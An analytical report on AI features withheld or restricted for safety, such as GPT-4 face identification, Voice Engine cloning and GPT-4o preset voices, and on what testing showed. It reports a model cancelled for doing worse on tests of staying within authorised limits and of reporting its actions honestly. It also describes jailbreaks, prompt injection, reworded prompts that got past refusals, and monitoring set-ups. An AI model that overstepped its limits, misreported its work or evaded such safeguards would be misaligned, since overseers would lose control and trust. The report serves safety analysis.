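# AI features held back or restricted on safety grounds, and what testing contributed

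## What it means to hold back a feature, and how testing can affect the decision

AI developers sometimes release a model but hold back one of its capabilities, citing safety. Meta did this in June 2024 with Chameleon, a family of models that can take in text and images and produce both. Meta tuned the models for safety, released them under a research-only licence and limited them to text output. In its announcement, Meta (2024) wrote that "risks remain" and that it was not releasing the image generation model for the time being, but it did not name a particular risk of generated images or cite any test of them. Tom's Guide's *Meta just dropped an open source GPT-4o style model* mentioned human evaluations that compared Chameleon's answers with those of Google's and OpenAI's models, but those evaluations measured quality rather than risk.

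A feature restriction is a decision to withhold or limit one ability of a model that is otherwise available. Withholding a whole model is a different decision. On 28 September 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI had chosen not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Two days later, Google kept its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Almost any kind of bad test result can count against a whole model, but a test can explain why a developer held back one ability and released the rest only if it concerns that ability.

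### Forms of restriction

Developers restrict features in several ways, often combining them or moving from one to another over time:

- No access: Meta kept Chameleon's image generation to itself.
- Named partners only: in September 2026 OpenAI planned to open the advanced cybersecurity abilities of its model Astra first to a small group of testers, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).
- Paying users only: in 2025 OpenAI opened Operator, an agent that works a web browser on the user's behalf, to paying subscribers first.
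- The developer's own app but not the API, the interface through which outside developers build a model into their own products: in early 2025 OpenAI offered deep research, which searches the web and writes long reports, in ChatGPT but not in the API.
- Fixed options instead of free input: in 2024 ChatGPT users could pick one of several preset voices but could not supply a recording for the system to copy.
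- Refusal of certain requests: in 2023 OpenAI trained GPT-4 to decline when a user asked it to identify a person in a photograph.

A developer has more control in its own app than through an API. Astra, for example, runs under a monitor that can pause a task when it detects possible unauthorised behaviour. In ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool Codex, the user may then get a request to review the action before the task continues. OpenAI wrote that through the API, the task stops. A confirmation step needs a person at a screen, and the developer can count on that only in its own product.

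Access tiers are levels of access that depend on who the user is, what they pay or what checks they have passed. Partners and paying subscribers, for example, are on different tiers. Staged access means opening a feature to a small group first and to more people later. "Research preview" is a developer's label for an early, limited release meant to gather experience, and users can't tell from the label alone which tests the feature has passed. When a model refuses a request, everyone may have the same model and the ability is still in it, so someone who finds the right wording (a "jailbreak") may be able to use it anyway.

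### The vocabulary of testing

An evaluation is a repeatable test that measures what a model can do, or how often it misbehaves or refuses. Measuring a dangerous ability requires a different set-up from measuring refusals, because testers try to prevent refusals, as a determined attacker would. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses the test questions, at its strongest settings and with the best supporting software available. OpenAI treats even these results as a lower bound on the model's ability, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model. Its evaluations for biological weapons cover five stages, from the first idea to release of the agent.

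Testers measure refusals by leaving them in place and trying to get past them. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one set of jailbreak attempts seeking help with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates don't measure how good either model is at hacking, since a very capable model can refuse nearly every request and a model that never refuses can be nearly useless to an attacker.

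In red teaming, people deliberately try to make a system produce harm or to break its safeguards, before or after release. Developers now automate part of this work. Red teamers look for failures nobody had thought to test for, so they usually report a list of failures rather than a failure rate. Their findings can also be reused as tests. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds against each new model to check that the earlier fixes still work.

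Developers report much of this in a system card, the document that sets out a system's tests, risks and safeguards. They can change a card after publishing it. In September 2026 OpenAI (2026) corrected figures from misconfigured health tests in the card for GPT-6 Astra, and a week later added an appendix on "dots", a new kind of always-on agent running on the same model. To find out what a developer knew when it made a decision, readers have to check when each result was added to the card.

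A safeguard is anything added to reduce harm, such as refusal training, a filter, a confirmation step or monitoring. Many filters and monitors rely on a classifier, a separate model that labels inputs or outputs so that the system can block the harmful ones. Some newer classifiers read the model's internal activity instead. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a set-up for the company's own research in which detectors of this sort, which need little compute, check every token (a small piece of text) the model produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that are slower and use more compute.

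Agents that browse the web or read email bring a further problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file for the agent to follow. This can happen even when the user makes a harmless request, such as asking for a summary of their messages. Testers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks in a test that achieve their aim. If 12 of 120 planted instructions work, the rate is 10%. An ordinary user's chance of harm differs from this rate because it also depends on how often people encounter such attacks and how skilled real attackers are compared with the testers.

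With voice and video the concern is often a person's likeness, meaning their recognizable face, body or voice.

### The release rule of OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework

On 18 December 2023 OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a policy that tied the release of a model to test results. The framework dealt with catastrophic risk, which it defined as risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or the severe harm or death of many people. OpenAI would rate a model low, medium, high or critical in each of four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion, which OpenAI dropped in 2025; and model autonomy.

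OpenAI planned to run the same evaluations on two versions of a model, one without safeguards, including variants tuned for the misuse in question, and one with safeguards in place. The release rule used the highest of the four category ratings with safeguards. OpenAI could deploy a model only if that rating was medium or below, and could develop it further only if it was high or below. In the cybersecurity levels below, an exploit is a working method of attack, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.

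| Rating with safeguards | What the model can do in cybersecurity (shortened) | Deploy? | Develop further? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Help only with side tasks such as translation | Yes | Yes |
| Medium | Make attackers much more productive at key tasks, for example by halving the time | Yes | Yes |
| High | Find and demonstrate valuable exploits against well-protected targets without human help, or carry out an attack from a detailed plan | No | Yes |
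| Critical | Build zero-day exploits of every severity across all software without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a bare goal | No | No |

People still had to turn the scores into a decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group would weigh the evidence and make a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which could also decide without the group. The board could overrule its decisions. OpenAI called its own estimates of the levels "speculative".

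The rule governs models and provides little guidance on single features, partly because it concerns much more severe harm. A tool that names a stranger from a photograph, or copies one person's voice to defraud a relative, can seriously harm an individual without causing anywhere near hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Some of these abilities could add to a persuasion score, but the framework did not rate any of them separately.

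The rule also set only a maximum risk level. A model rated medium could be released with every feature enabled, and if OpenAI still held one back, it did so for a reason outside the rule. When OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025, it removed the "low" and "medium" levels because, it said, they had played no operational part. It added that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, had so far not been capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. If so, the rule is very unlikely to have forced anyone to restrict a feature in those areas before then. It also cannot explain the limits OpenAI put on GPT-4's image input earlier in 2023, before the framework existed.

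The rule's one real link to feature restrictions is OpenAI's parenthetical remark that limiting deployment to trusted parties might count as a safeguard. A developer facing a high rating could therefore, in principle, lower it to medium by restricting who can use the dangerous ability. The framework did not specify how narrow the access would have to be, or when it could widen again.

The "medium or below" rule was still in force in February 2025, when OpenAI (2025) restated it in an update on its voluntary commitments. The April version replaced it with a rule that let OpenAI release a model with High capability if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The new version also came closer to covering features, because "significant new features" on an existing model could trigger new testing, but only if they could plausibly push the system over a threshold that earlier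 safeguards did not address. In practice, OpenAI had already gone somewhat further. When it announced the new version, it listed Operator and deep research, which users know as products, among the releases for which it had published findings.

### Where testing can enter the decision

Testing can cause a restriction, shape the safeguards around a feature, or decide when the restriction ends. Each leaves a different kind of evidence.

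If a test caused a restriction, there should be a result dated before the decision. The case is stronger if the developer had also stated a threshold in advance, because without one almost any score can be called too high afterwards. Astra has both a threshold and an earlier result. OpenAI had a written definition of Critical hacking ability from April 2025, determined on 7 August 2026 that Astra might meet it, and announced the limits on access on 1 September. Meta's announcement about Chameleon gives neither a dated test result nor a threshold. Meta may still have run tests, but outsiders have no result to connect with the decision.

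Tests that shape safeguards produce a different kind of evidence. They compare the same measurement with and without the safeguard, or before and after a change to it, and check the result against a stated threshold for how well the safeguard must work. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI is to choose a safeguard, a way of measuring it and a threshold for each plausible route to severe harm. Published results often omit the threshold. The rise in refusals from 59% to 91.5% is a large improvement, but OpenAI's announcement didn't state the rate required for release, so a reader can't tell whether 80% would have delayed it. Such evidence can also explain the form a feature took at launch without explaining why it was held back before.

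When a test ends a restriction, access changes after a new result. This pattern is the easiest to misread, because a developer that plans to open a feature in stages will probably keep testing between them, so each widening will follow some new result whether or not that result influenced the decision. It is more useful to ask whether a bad result would have kept the feature closed. A bad result can stop the release of a whole model, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that OpenAI cancelled the model's release, which had been expected in ChatGPT and Codex the following month, after it did worse than its predecessor on two internal evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within authorised limits, and the other tested how it reported what it had done. For a single feature, the equivalent would be postponing its opening, or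 restricting it again, after a poor score.

### Rival explanations

A developer that gives safety as its reason may have other reasons as well, and five need checking in every case.

Law is the easiest reason to spot when a restriction follows a border. *Llama Herd Expands* noted that when Meta released Llama 3.2, a family of downloadable models, its image processing was not available in the European Union. The border alone doesn't prove that the motive was legal, but if the feature itself were dangerous, the danger would be hard to confine to one side of the border.

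If a developer limits a feature because it lacks computing capacity, access should widen as it adds hardware or cuts costs, even without a new safety result. This reason is hard to separate from safety because safeguards also use computing power. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its internal research takes roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports a "significant compute cost" for monitoring the released GPT-6 Astra whenever it uses tools. A company short of chips might limit a feature that needs such monitoring for reasons of both capacity and safety.

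A developer concerned about its reputation would worry most about harms that make embarrassing headlines, whether or not they are the most common or serious. A restriction that appears within days of a scandal, with no new measurements, fits this motive well. It may still be a sensible safety decision, since a scandal can be the first evidence of a harm that the tests missed.

Copyright matters mostly for images, music and video. Limits set for copyright reasons would protect fictional characters, living artists or particular studios, and would loosen after a licensing deal.

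The remaining possibility is a commercial tier. Companies routinely sell new features to their highest-paying customers first, which keeps the number of early users small and gives the developer time to find faults. But this selects users only by whether they can pay. If safety is the reason for a paid tier, there should be some evidence besides the price, such as extra monitoring of those users or a condition that must be met before wider release.

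## GPT-4's image input and the identification of people, 2023

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, the model could accept images as well as text, but the public could use only text input. In its launch announcement, *GPT-4*, the company called image input a research preview and said it was working with a single partner to prepare the feature for wider availability. It did not name any danger from images. Fast Company Middle East reported that OpenAI was doing additional safety tests in the meantime.

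OpenAI finished training GPT-4V, its name for GPT-4 with image input, in 2022, according to the *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which OpenAI published when it released image input. The same training produced the model's handling of both text and images, so OpenAI had no separate vision model left to build in 2023.

### The pilots

OpenAI's partner was Be My Eyes, a Danish company whose app connects blind and low-vision people with sighted volunteers. In early February 2023, before the GPT-4 launch, Be My Eyes gave a small group of its employees an assistant built on the model, according to OpenAI's *Be My Eyes*. The assistant, later named Be My AI, describes photos that users take with their phones and answers questions about them.

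From March to early August, nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested the assistant. By September the group had grown to 16,000, who asked for an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. Testers reported that the model could make basic mistakes with great confidence. In one case, it described an item that was not on the menu. Be My Eyes told users not to rely on the assistant for reading prescriptions, checking ingredients for allergens or crossing the street. OpenAI wrote that such errors became noticeably rarer and milder during the test, but it gave no error rates.

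OpenAI also gave image input to more than a thousand alpha testers over three months. It then analysed a sample of their traffic from July and August 2023 to see how people used the model to identify others, get medical advice and solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. In 20% of the sampled prompts, users wanted a general explanation or description of an image, with questions such as "what", "where" or "who is this?". That figure covers all general questions about images, and OpenAI did not publish a separate one for identifying people. The sample shows that ordinary users asked the model who people were, without being told to attack it.

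### The blurred faces and the September opening

During the summer OpenAI began hiding faces from the model. The New York Times reported the change in July 2023, in a story that Deccan Herald reprinted as *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*. One tester was Jonathan Mosen, the blind chief executive of an employment agency in New Zealand, who had been using the app to tell shampoo from shower gel in a hotel bathroom. The app then stopped giving him information about people's faces, with the explanation that they had been obscured for privacy reasons.

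Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, told the newspaper that the model could identify mainly public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page. It recognized OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but not the company's other employees. Agarwal also expected the model to get some names wrong. Given a photo of one famous technology executive, for example, it might name another. OpenAI also worried that the model would make judgements about a person's gender or emotional state.

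On 25 September OpenAI announced that ChatGPT Plus and Enterprise subscribers would get image input over the next two weeks. OpenAI wrote in *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023) that it had taken technical measures to limit what ChatGPT could say about people, because the model was not always accurate and such systems should respect privacy.

OpenAI had therefore imposed two restrictions. The first kept all image input from the public for about six months. The second stopped the model from naming people and making certain judgements about them, and stayed in place after the first ended.

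### How OpenAI tested identification

OpenAI tested identification with photographs of people with different degrees of fame. It used two public collections of celebrity photos and a set of pictures of members of the US Congress for public figures, and pictures of employees for semi-private and private individuals.

OpenAI measured how often GPT-4 refused requests to identify people and how accurate its answers were. For all tests of this type, OpenAI defined accuracy as how often the model picked the right answer out of five options. It reported that it could get the model to refuse identification requests more than 98% of the time and "steer its accuracy rate to 0%".

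The 0% score measures the safeguard, so it does not show whether the model could recognize people. A model that recognized nobody and picked one of the five options at random would be right about 20% of the time. If it refused 98% of the requests and guessed on the rest, it would be right about 0.4% of the time, which rounds to zero. A model that recognized every face could also score close to zero if it refused nearly every request.

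OpenAI measured the model's ability to identify people separately, in an appendix to the card. It tested whether the model could pick a person out of one or more pictures after seeing a reference photo, and whether it could name prominent celebrities and politicians from a single image alone. The chart of those results shows what the model could do with faces, but the main text of the card presents the 0% figure first.

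The headline result also combines groups for whom the safeguard mattered to very different degrees. According to Agarwal, the model could not recognize most of OpenAI's own staff, so refusing to name them withheld little. Refusals were probably the main reason it did not name members of Congress and film stars. OpenAI did not report separate refusal rates for the groups, the number of photographs, or whether any prompts tried to trick the model into answering.

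### What the outside red teamers changed

The published evidence on identification comes from OpenAI's internal evaluations and its sample of user traffic, not from external red teaming. In the card, OpenAI listed six areas of external red teaming, none of which was identification: scientific proficiency, medical advice, stereotyping and ungrounded inferences, disinformation, hateful content, and weaknesses in how the model handles images. OpenAI picked these six because the feedback on them was especially useful, so some red teamers may well have tried to get the model to name people too.

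Red teamers changed how the model talked about people. They found that early versions often produced stereotypes when asked to choose between options and then explain the choice. When a user asked for advice for a woman in a picture, the model talked about body weight and body positivity. Such responses rest on ungrounded inferences, which are conclusions that nothing in the picture or the prompt justifies, such as an answer to "what job does she have?" about a stranger in a photo.

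OpenAI collected red-teaming prompts that asked for ungrounded inferences about a person, had people review them, and trained the model to refuse them. A user who uploaded a portrait and asked about the person's personality type was now supposed to get a short apology. After this training, the model refused 100% of requests for ungrounded inferences in OpenAI's internal tests. Only 50% of the refusals had the correct style, which OpenAI defined as concise, up from 7.5% before the training.

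The strictness of OpenAI's limits evidently depended on more than how badly the model did in tests. OpenAI also tested how well the model recognized race, gender and age, and found similar accuracy across demographic groups. It still had the model refuse most requests about such traits, reasoning that similar accuracy would not prevent some groups from being harmed more than others. When medically trained red teamers tested the model on medical images, it gave inconsistent readings of the same scans and sometimes confused the left and right sides of the body. OpenAI declared the model unfit for any medical function, but the system card describes no training to refuse medical questions.

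### The objection from blind users

Many blind testers thought that hiding faces went too far. They wanted descriptions of their own appearance and of people they met or saw on social media. Mosen felt that he should have the same access to information as a sighted person. On 18 September, a week before image input opened, Be My Eyes took up the complaint in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023). The company distinguished describing faces from identifying people and asked only for description. It wrote that without basic descriptions of faces, blind people had trouble checking their own appearance or enjoying family photos.

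I think that is a strong objection to blurring in particular.

Blurring a face before the image reaches the model prevents the model from naming the person, but also from describing a smile or a beard. A trained refusal can be narrower, because the model receives the whole image and declines to answer only some questions about it.

OpenAI accepted much of the argument. It wrote that it was designing safeguards that would let Be My Eyes describe faces and people without naming them, and that it hoped someday to let blind users identify people as sighted people do. It gave no date for either, and did not say what test result would show that the safeguards were good enough. The pilot's blind testers showed OpenAI what blind users lost when the model refused, which its refusal tests could not do because they counted every refusal as a success.

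### Law, computing capacity and industry custom

Privacy law is the obvious alternative explanation for the limits on faces. The New York Times reported that naming people could cause OpenAI legal trouble in places such as Illinois and Europe, where companies need people's consent to use their biometric information, including faceprints (records of a face's measurable features). Be My Eyes wrote that it and OpenAI had to follow "an emerging patchwork of national and international laws", and OpenAI mentioned privacy law in its card.

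OpenAI's limits also applied outside Illinois and Europe, but this is weak evidence against a legal motive. The person in a photograph may live in a different place from the user who uploads it, so blocking users by location would not reliably protect the people the law covers. A cautious lawyer might well recommend one rule for everyone. But biometric law does not easily explain why OpenAI stopped the model from guessing a stranger's job, and it does not explain why the public had to wait six months to upload pictures with no people in them, such as a photo of a fridge.

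A shortage of chips could explain that wait. In its launch announcement, OpenAI expected to be "severely capacity constrained" in serving even text-only GPT-4 to subscribers. In May 2023 Altman met about 20 developers and startup founders in London, one of whom, Raza Habib, published an account of the meeting. Kahn (2023), in *A blog post detailed a Sam Altman freakout*, reported that the shortage was delaying new features and that Altman had planned image input for 2024. A surviving copy of Habib's post, *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman*, states directly that OpenAI could not extend image input to everyone until more chips came online.

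This account of a private meeting comes from one participant and was removed at OpenAI's request, and neither Habib nor OpenAI answered Fortune's questions about it. Still, it gives a specific reason for the delay, from a time when OpenAI had published no safety results about images. OpenAI opened the feature to paying users in September, some months ahead of the reported plan. It may have obtained the chips sooner than it expected, or decided to limit demand by starting with subscribers. Competition may also have hastened the release, since Google's chatbot Bard was already analysing images in July.

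Access kept widening. By February 2024, blind people could get GPT-4's descriptions for free in two phone apps, or through a pay-per-use add-on on Windows, according to AFB's *GPT-4 Image Recognition* (2024).

A shortage of computing power does much less to explain the limits on identification, because a model that has already processed a photograph needs little more to add a name. The shortage could explain the delay to image input as a whole, and the law could explain the limits on faces, but neither is an alternative explanation for both.

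Industry custom also favoured caution. The New York Times wrote that a public tool for naming people would push the boundaries of what American technology companies generally considered acceptable. The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* described how competitors behaved that July. Google's chatbot, Bard, refused to comment on pictures of people, famous or not, and deleted the upload. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, blurred faces but suggested other ways to find the person, such as a reverse image search. Google's visual search tool, Lens, correctly named Altman from a photo, so Google evidently had the technology and chose a different rule for Bard.

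### Naming people in photos since 2023

OpenAI kept the restriction on later models. In the April 2025 system card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) reported that it trained such models to refuse to identify a person from an image. It now published separate scores, with 1 as a perfect score, for ordinary prompts and for adversarial prompts, which try to get around the refusal.

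| Model | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (older model) | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| o4-mini | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| o3 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

A single refusal rate can hide how a model handles adversarial prompts. All three models did perfectly when someone simply asked for a name, but o1 fell well short when the prompts were adversarial. If the 98% rate from 2023 came mostly from ordinary requests, it would be weak evidence of how the model would respond to a determined user.

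Max Woolf, a data scientist and blogger, compared six companies' models in July 2025. In Woolf (2025), in *LLMs can now identify public figures in images*,

 he gave each of them the same instruction to name the notable people in a picture.

| Model | Barack Obama | Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg | Four actors on a film poster |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | Refused | Refused | Refused |
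| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | Described the scene, gave no name | Gave no names | Named the film, not the actors |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | Correct | Right names, wrong order | Wrong names |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (Mistral) | Correct | One name wrong | Wrong names |
| Qwen 2.5-VL (Alibaba) | Correct | Correct | Named the characters, not the actors |

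When Woolf reworded the instruction, the OpenAI and Anthropic models named the public figures mostly correctly, so their refusals were not due to an inability to recognize them. The errors in the table also support Agarwal's worry about false names. Mistral's model mistook Chan for Sheryl Sandberg, a former Meta executive. None of the six models identified Woolf himself from a photo, although it had been his profile picture since 2018.

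Google's Bard had refused every picture of a person, but two years later the company's Gemini chatbot named Obama both in the web app and through the API. Woolf attributed the differences between companies to how they trained their models, and cited no safety test behind Google's more permissive behaviour. OpenAI's model still would not name a former president two years after the company told The New York Times, in 2023, that it was considering letting well-known people opt out of being recognized, as Google did for its celebrity recognition software.

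As of October 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* also prohibited building facial recognition databases without people's consent and identifying people remotely in public spaces in real time. They restricted the use of a person's likeness without consent, which is more relevant to generated video. Unlike a model's refusal to name someone, enforcement of these rules depends on OpenAI noticing violations.

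These results describe 2025 models, and it is less certain how the 2026 models behave. OpenAI now labels the o3 and o4-mini system as no longer in production, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since Woolf's test. OpenAI's refusal to name people lasted from 2023 through at least mid-2025, so it probably carried over to the newer models.

It is also debatable how much protection the refusals give. Someone who wants to identify a stranger has better tools than a chatbot, such as Clearview AI and PimEyes, which search for faces across the internet. Indicator's *How good are generalist AI tools at identifying public figures in videos* noted in 2025 that dedicated facial recognition tools usually give the most accurate results. But a chatbot that identifies faces makes this ability available to a vast number of people who would never seek out such a service. Woolf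 did not consider the naming of public figures a major harm, but warned that future models might start to recognize people who are not public figures.

### What testing contributed at each point

OpenAI held back GPT-4's image input in March 2023, and no published test shows why. The launch announcement included scores on academic vision benchmarks, but these measured skill rather than risk. More than 50 experts had tested GPT-4 for risks, but OpenAI did not link any of their findings to the delay in releasing image input.

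OpenAI collected most of its traffic sample too late for it to have prompted the blurring of faces. The sample came from July and August, and Mosen had already lost the descriptions when The New York Times published its story in mid-July. Agarwal's remarks show that OpenAI knew by then whom the model could and couldn't recognize, so some internal testing probably influenced the decision. OpenAI published no dated score or threshold that would confirm this.

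Testing had its clearest effect on the safeguards. OpenAI used red teamers' prompts directly in training the model to refuse unfounded judgements about people, and it used the traffic sample to refine its evaluations and safeguards before the wider release.

For the September launch, OpenAI disclosed a target for only one risk, that users would put forbidden requests in screenshots to get them past the text filters. OpenAI added a tool that reads and checks the text in images, tested the system on screenshots of requests it should refuse, and reported meeting its internal target of a 100% refusal rate. Missing that target could plausibly have delayed the launch. For identification, OpenAI reported a refusal rate of "more than 98%" but disclosed no target.

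Measuring how often the model refused to name people could not have settled whether to lift the limit on naming them. In the closing pages of the system card, OpenAI asked whether models should identify public figures such as Alan Turing from their images, and whether blind people should get special consideration. It planned to take those questions to the public.

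## Voice Engine and the restriction to preset voices, from 2024

Voice Engine is an OpenAI model that reads text aloud in a person's voice, given a 15-second recording of that person. OpenAI developed it in late 2022 and built it into ChatGPT and the API in 2023, but only with voices the company had chosen. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that it would not yet let the public copy other voices. By then ChatGPT users had been listening to the model for six months, whereas the public had no access to GPT-4's image input while OpenAI held it back.

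### How the model copies a voice

OpenAI outlined the method in *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (June 2024). The model learned from recordings paired with transcripts to predict the sounds a speaker would most probably make for a given text, across different voices, accents and speaking styles. To produce new speech, it uses a process called diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until the result closely matches how the person in the sample would say the words.

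OpenAI does not train Voice Engine on each new speaker. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, had assumed that it did, but then compared the voice recording to a prompt, because it guides the model's output without changing the model itself. OpenAI therefore had no separate cloning model to withhold. Anyone who can give Voice Engine a recording can use it to copy a voice, so OpenAI had to restrict who could supply recordings.

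### One model with three kinds of access

| Date | Where OpenAI used Voice Engine | Who supplied the voices |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | ChatGPT's voice mode | Voice actors chosen by OpenAI |
| November 2023 | Text-to-speech API, open to developers | Voice actors, for six preset voices |
| Late 2023 onwards | Private test, announced in March 2024 | A few partners, with each speaker's consent |

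OpenAI began choosing voices for ChatGPT in May 2023 with help from professional actors, talent agencies and casting directors. It wrote that it launched the model only for this use because the capabilities presented new risks. Actors recorded a 15-second sample for each of the API's six preset voices, so each voice is a clone made from the same kind of short recording that a partner would upload. Developers could use the API to read any blog post aloud in a preset voice, but not to clone the blogger's voice.

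### The March 2024 decision

On 29 March 2024, OpenAI wrote in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* that it was choosing to "preview but not widely release this technology at this time". It also named some of the partners using Voice Engine. Age of Learning, an education company, used the model for voice-overs and spoken replies to pupils. HeyGen translated customers' videos while keeping the speaker's voice, and Dimagi gave community health workers feedback in Swahili and Sheng. Livox, which makes a communication app for people who cannot speak, used it to offer them less robotic voices.

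Doctors at Lifespan, a health system in Rhode Island, used Voice Engine to recreate the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. They took the voice sample from a video she had recorded for a school project.

OpenAI set the partners four terms:

- They could not impersonate a person or organization without consent or a legal right to do so.
- They had to get explicit and informed consent from the original speaker.
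- They could not build ways for individual users to create their own voices.
- They had to tell listeners that the voices were AI-generated.

OpenAI also watermarked the audio, so that it could trace a clip back to Voice Engine, and monitored how partners used the model. The third term excluded some people who could have benefited. A patient at Lifespan could get her voice back through her doctors, but someone with the same condition elsewhere could not upload an old video and recreate their voice at home.

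OpenAI named two further conditions for any broad release, by itself or others. A service should verify that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice, and it should keep a "no-go voice list" that detects and blocks voices too similar to those of prominent figures. Verification would protect anyone whose recordings are online, and the list would help protect politicians even if verification failed.

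### The stated reasons

OpenAI gave three reasons for holding back Voice Engine. It wrote that the risks of imitating people's voices were "especially top of mind in an election year", it cited its voluntary commitments on AI safety, and it wanted society to prepare. It called on banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity, and asked for policies to protect people's voices, public education about deceptive AI content, and better ways to trace where audio and video come from.

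In June, OpenAI wrote that it had tested an early prototype of Voice Engine on public and private voice samples to learn its capabilities and limits, and that this work had informed its safeguards. It did not publish the findings. Neither the March post nor the June follow-up reports a measured risk or a threshold for release, and neither mentions the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had published in December 2023.

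Testers could have measured several of the dangers, for example by counting how often a clone passed a bank's voice check or how often people mistook it for a relative on the phone. OpenAI's advice to banks suggests that the company expected good clones to pass, but it gave no pass rate. Testers can also check a no-go list by trying to create voices similar to those on it and counting how many the system allows.

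The Japan Times (2024) provides the best evidence of why OpenAI scaled back the release. At a press briefing earlier in March, OpenAI had said it planned to offer the tool to as many as 100 developers through an application process. By the end of the month it had shared the tool with about 10. A spokesperson attributed the change to feedback from policymakers, industry experts, educators and creatives. OpenAI had been showing the technology to policymakers since the summer of 2023, so they could base their advice on demonstrations as well as argument.

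Concern for its reputation could have led OpenAI to the same decision. Fortune (2024) reported that authorities in New Hampshire were investigating robocalls that used an AI-generated imitation of President Joe Biden's voice and had reached thousands of voters just before the presidential primary. A similar call made with Voice Engine would have harmed voters and badly damaged OpenAI's reputation. Safety and reputation are hard to separate as motives here because both call for the same restriction.

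A shortage of computing power is a much weaker explanation for the restriction to preset voices than it was for image input. OpenAI described Voice Engine as a small model and was already running it for ChatGPT users and API customers. Reading a text in a custom voice should not take much more computing power than reading it in a preset one.

### GPT-4o and the voice that changed by itself

GPT-4o, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, raised the same problem because it can also imitate a voice from its audio input. Voice Engine turns finished text into speech, whereas GPT-4o takes in and produces text, audio and images with a single neural network. It can therefore answer a spoken question directly in speech, in about a third of a second on average.

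On 7 June 2024 OpenAI announced that it would restrict GPT-4o's speech to preset voices at general release, "consistent with our cautious approach to releasing Voice Engine". External red teaming of the model had begun in early March and continued until late June. Early findings may have supported the decision, but OpenAI presented the restriction as an extension of its existing policy. It did not publish the red teaming results until August, in its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024).

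More than 100 outside red teamers took part. Between them they spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries.

| Phase | Red teamers | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early versions, with speech and text, one exchange at a time |
| 2 | 30 | Versions with the first safeguards, with images as an added input and some longer conversations |
| 3 | 65 | Later versions and release candidates, with improved safeguards and image output |
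| 4 | 65 | Final candidates, in real-time conversation through the iPhone app |

OpenAI asked them to explore what the model could do, look for new risks and stress-test the safeguards it was developing. Their subjects included fraud and impersonation. OpenAI then used their material to build several of its quantitative evaluations.

During testing, OpenAI observed rare cases in which GPT-4o unintentionally imitated the user's voice. Tom's Guide's *GPT-4o voice is so good it could make users 'emotionally attached'* described one example, in which the model shouted "No" mid-conversation and then continued in a realistic copy of the user's voice. OpenAI did not say whether an outside red teamer or an employee first noticed the problem, or how often it occurred.

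Nobody in that conversation had uploaded a sample or asked for a clone. A ban on customers' recordings would not have stopped the model from copying the user's voice, because a voice model has to take the user's speech as input. OpenAI needed a safeguard that also checked the model's output.

OpenAI used two safeguards to keep GPT-4o to its preset voices. It trained the model on example answers spoken in the approved voice. It also built a separate classifier that compares the speaker with the chosen preset voice while GPT-4o is generating speech. If they don't match, the classifier blocks the output and the conversation ends.

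OpenAI reported the classifier's recall, which is the share of real deviations it catches, and its precision, which is the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Language | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

In OpenAI's test, the classifier caught every "meaningful" deviation, and about 4 or 5 of every 100 alarms were false. The test material included speech in other preset voices, clips in which the model had switched to a voice from the prompt, and various human recordings. OpenAI concluded that the remaining risk was minimal.

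That is good evidence that the safeguard works on the kind of failure OpenAI had seen, but the perfect score is less exact than it looks because OpenAI did not publish the number of clips or define "meaningful". If it had tested 300 deviations and missed none, for example, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%. OpenAI also did not mention recordings made specifically to fool the classifier.

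The precision figures depend heavily on how common real deviations were in the test. Suppose, for illustration, that the model deviates from the preset voice in 1 of 10,000 ordinary conversations and the classifier wrongly stops 1 in 1,000 of the rest. It would then end 1 conversation correctly and about 10 by mistake, a precision of roughly 9%. A precision of 0.96 in a test therefore does not necessarily mean that 96% of interrupted users had heard a voice other than the preset one. OpenAI acknowledged that the system cut off more conversations than necessary, particularly in languages other than English.

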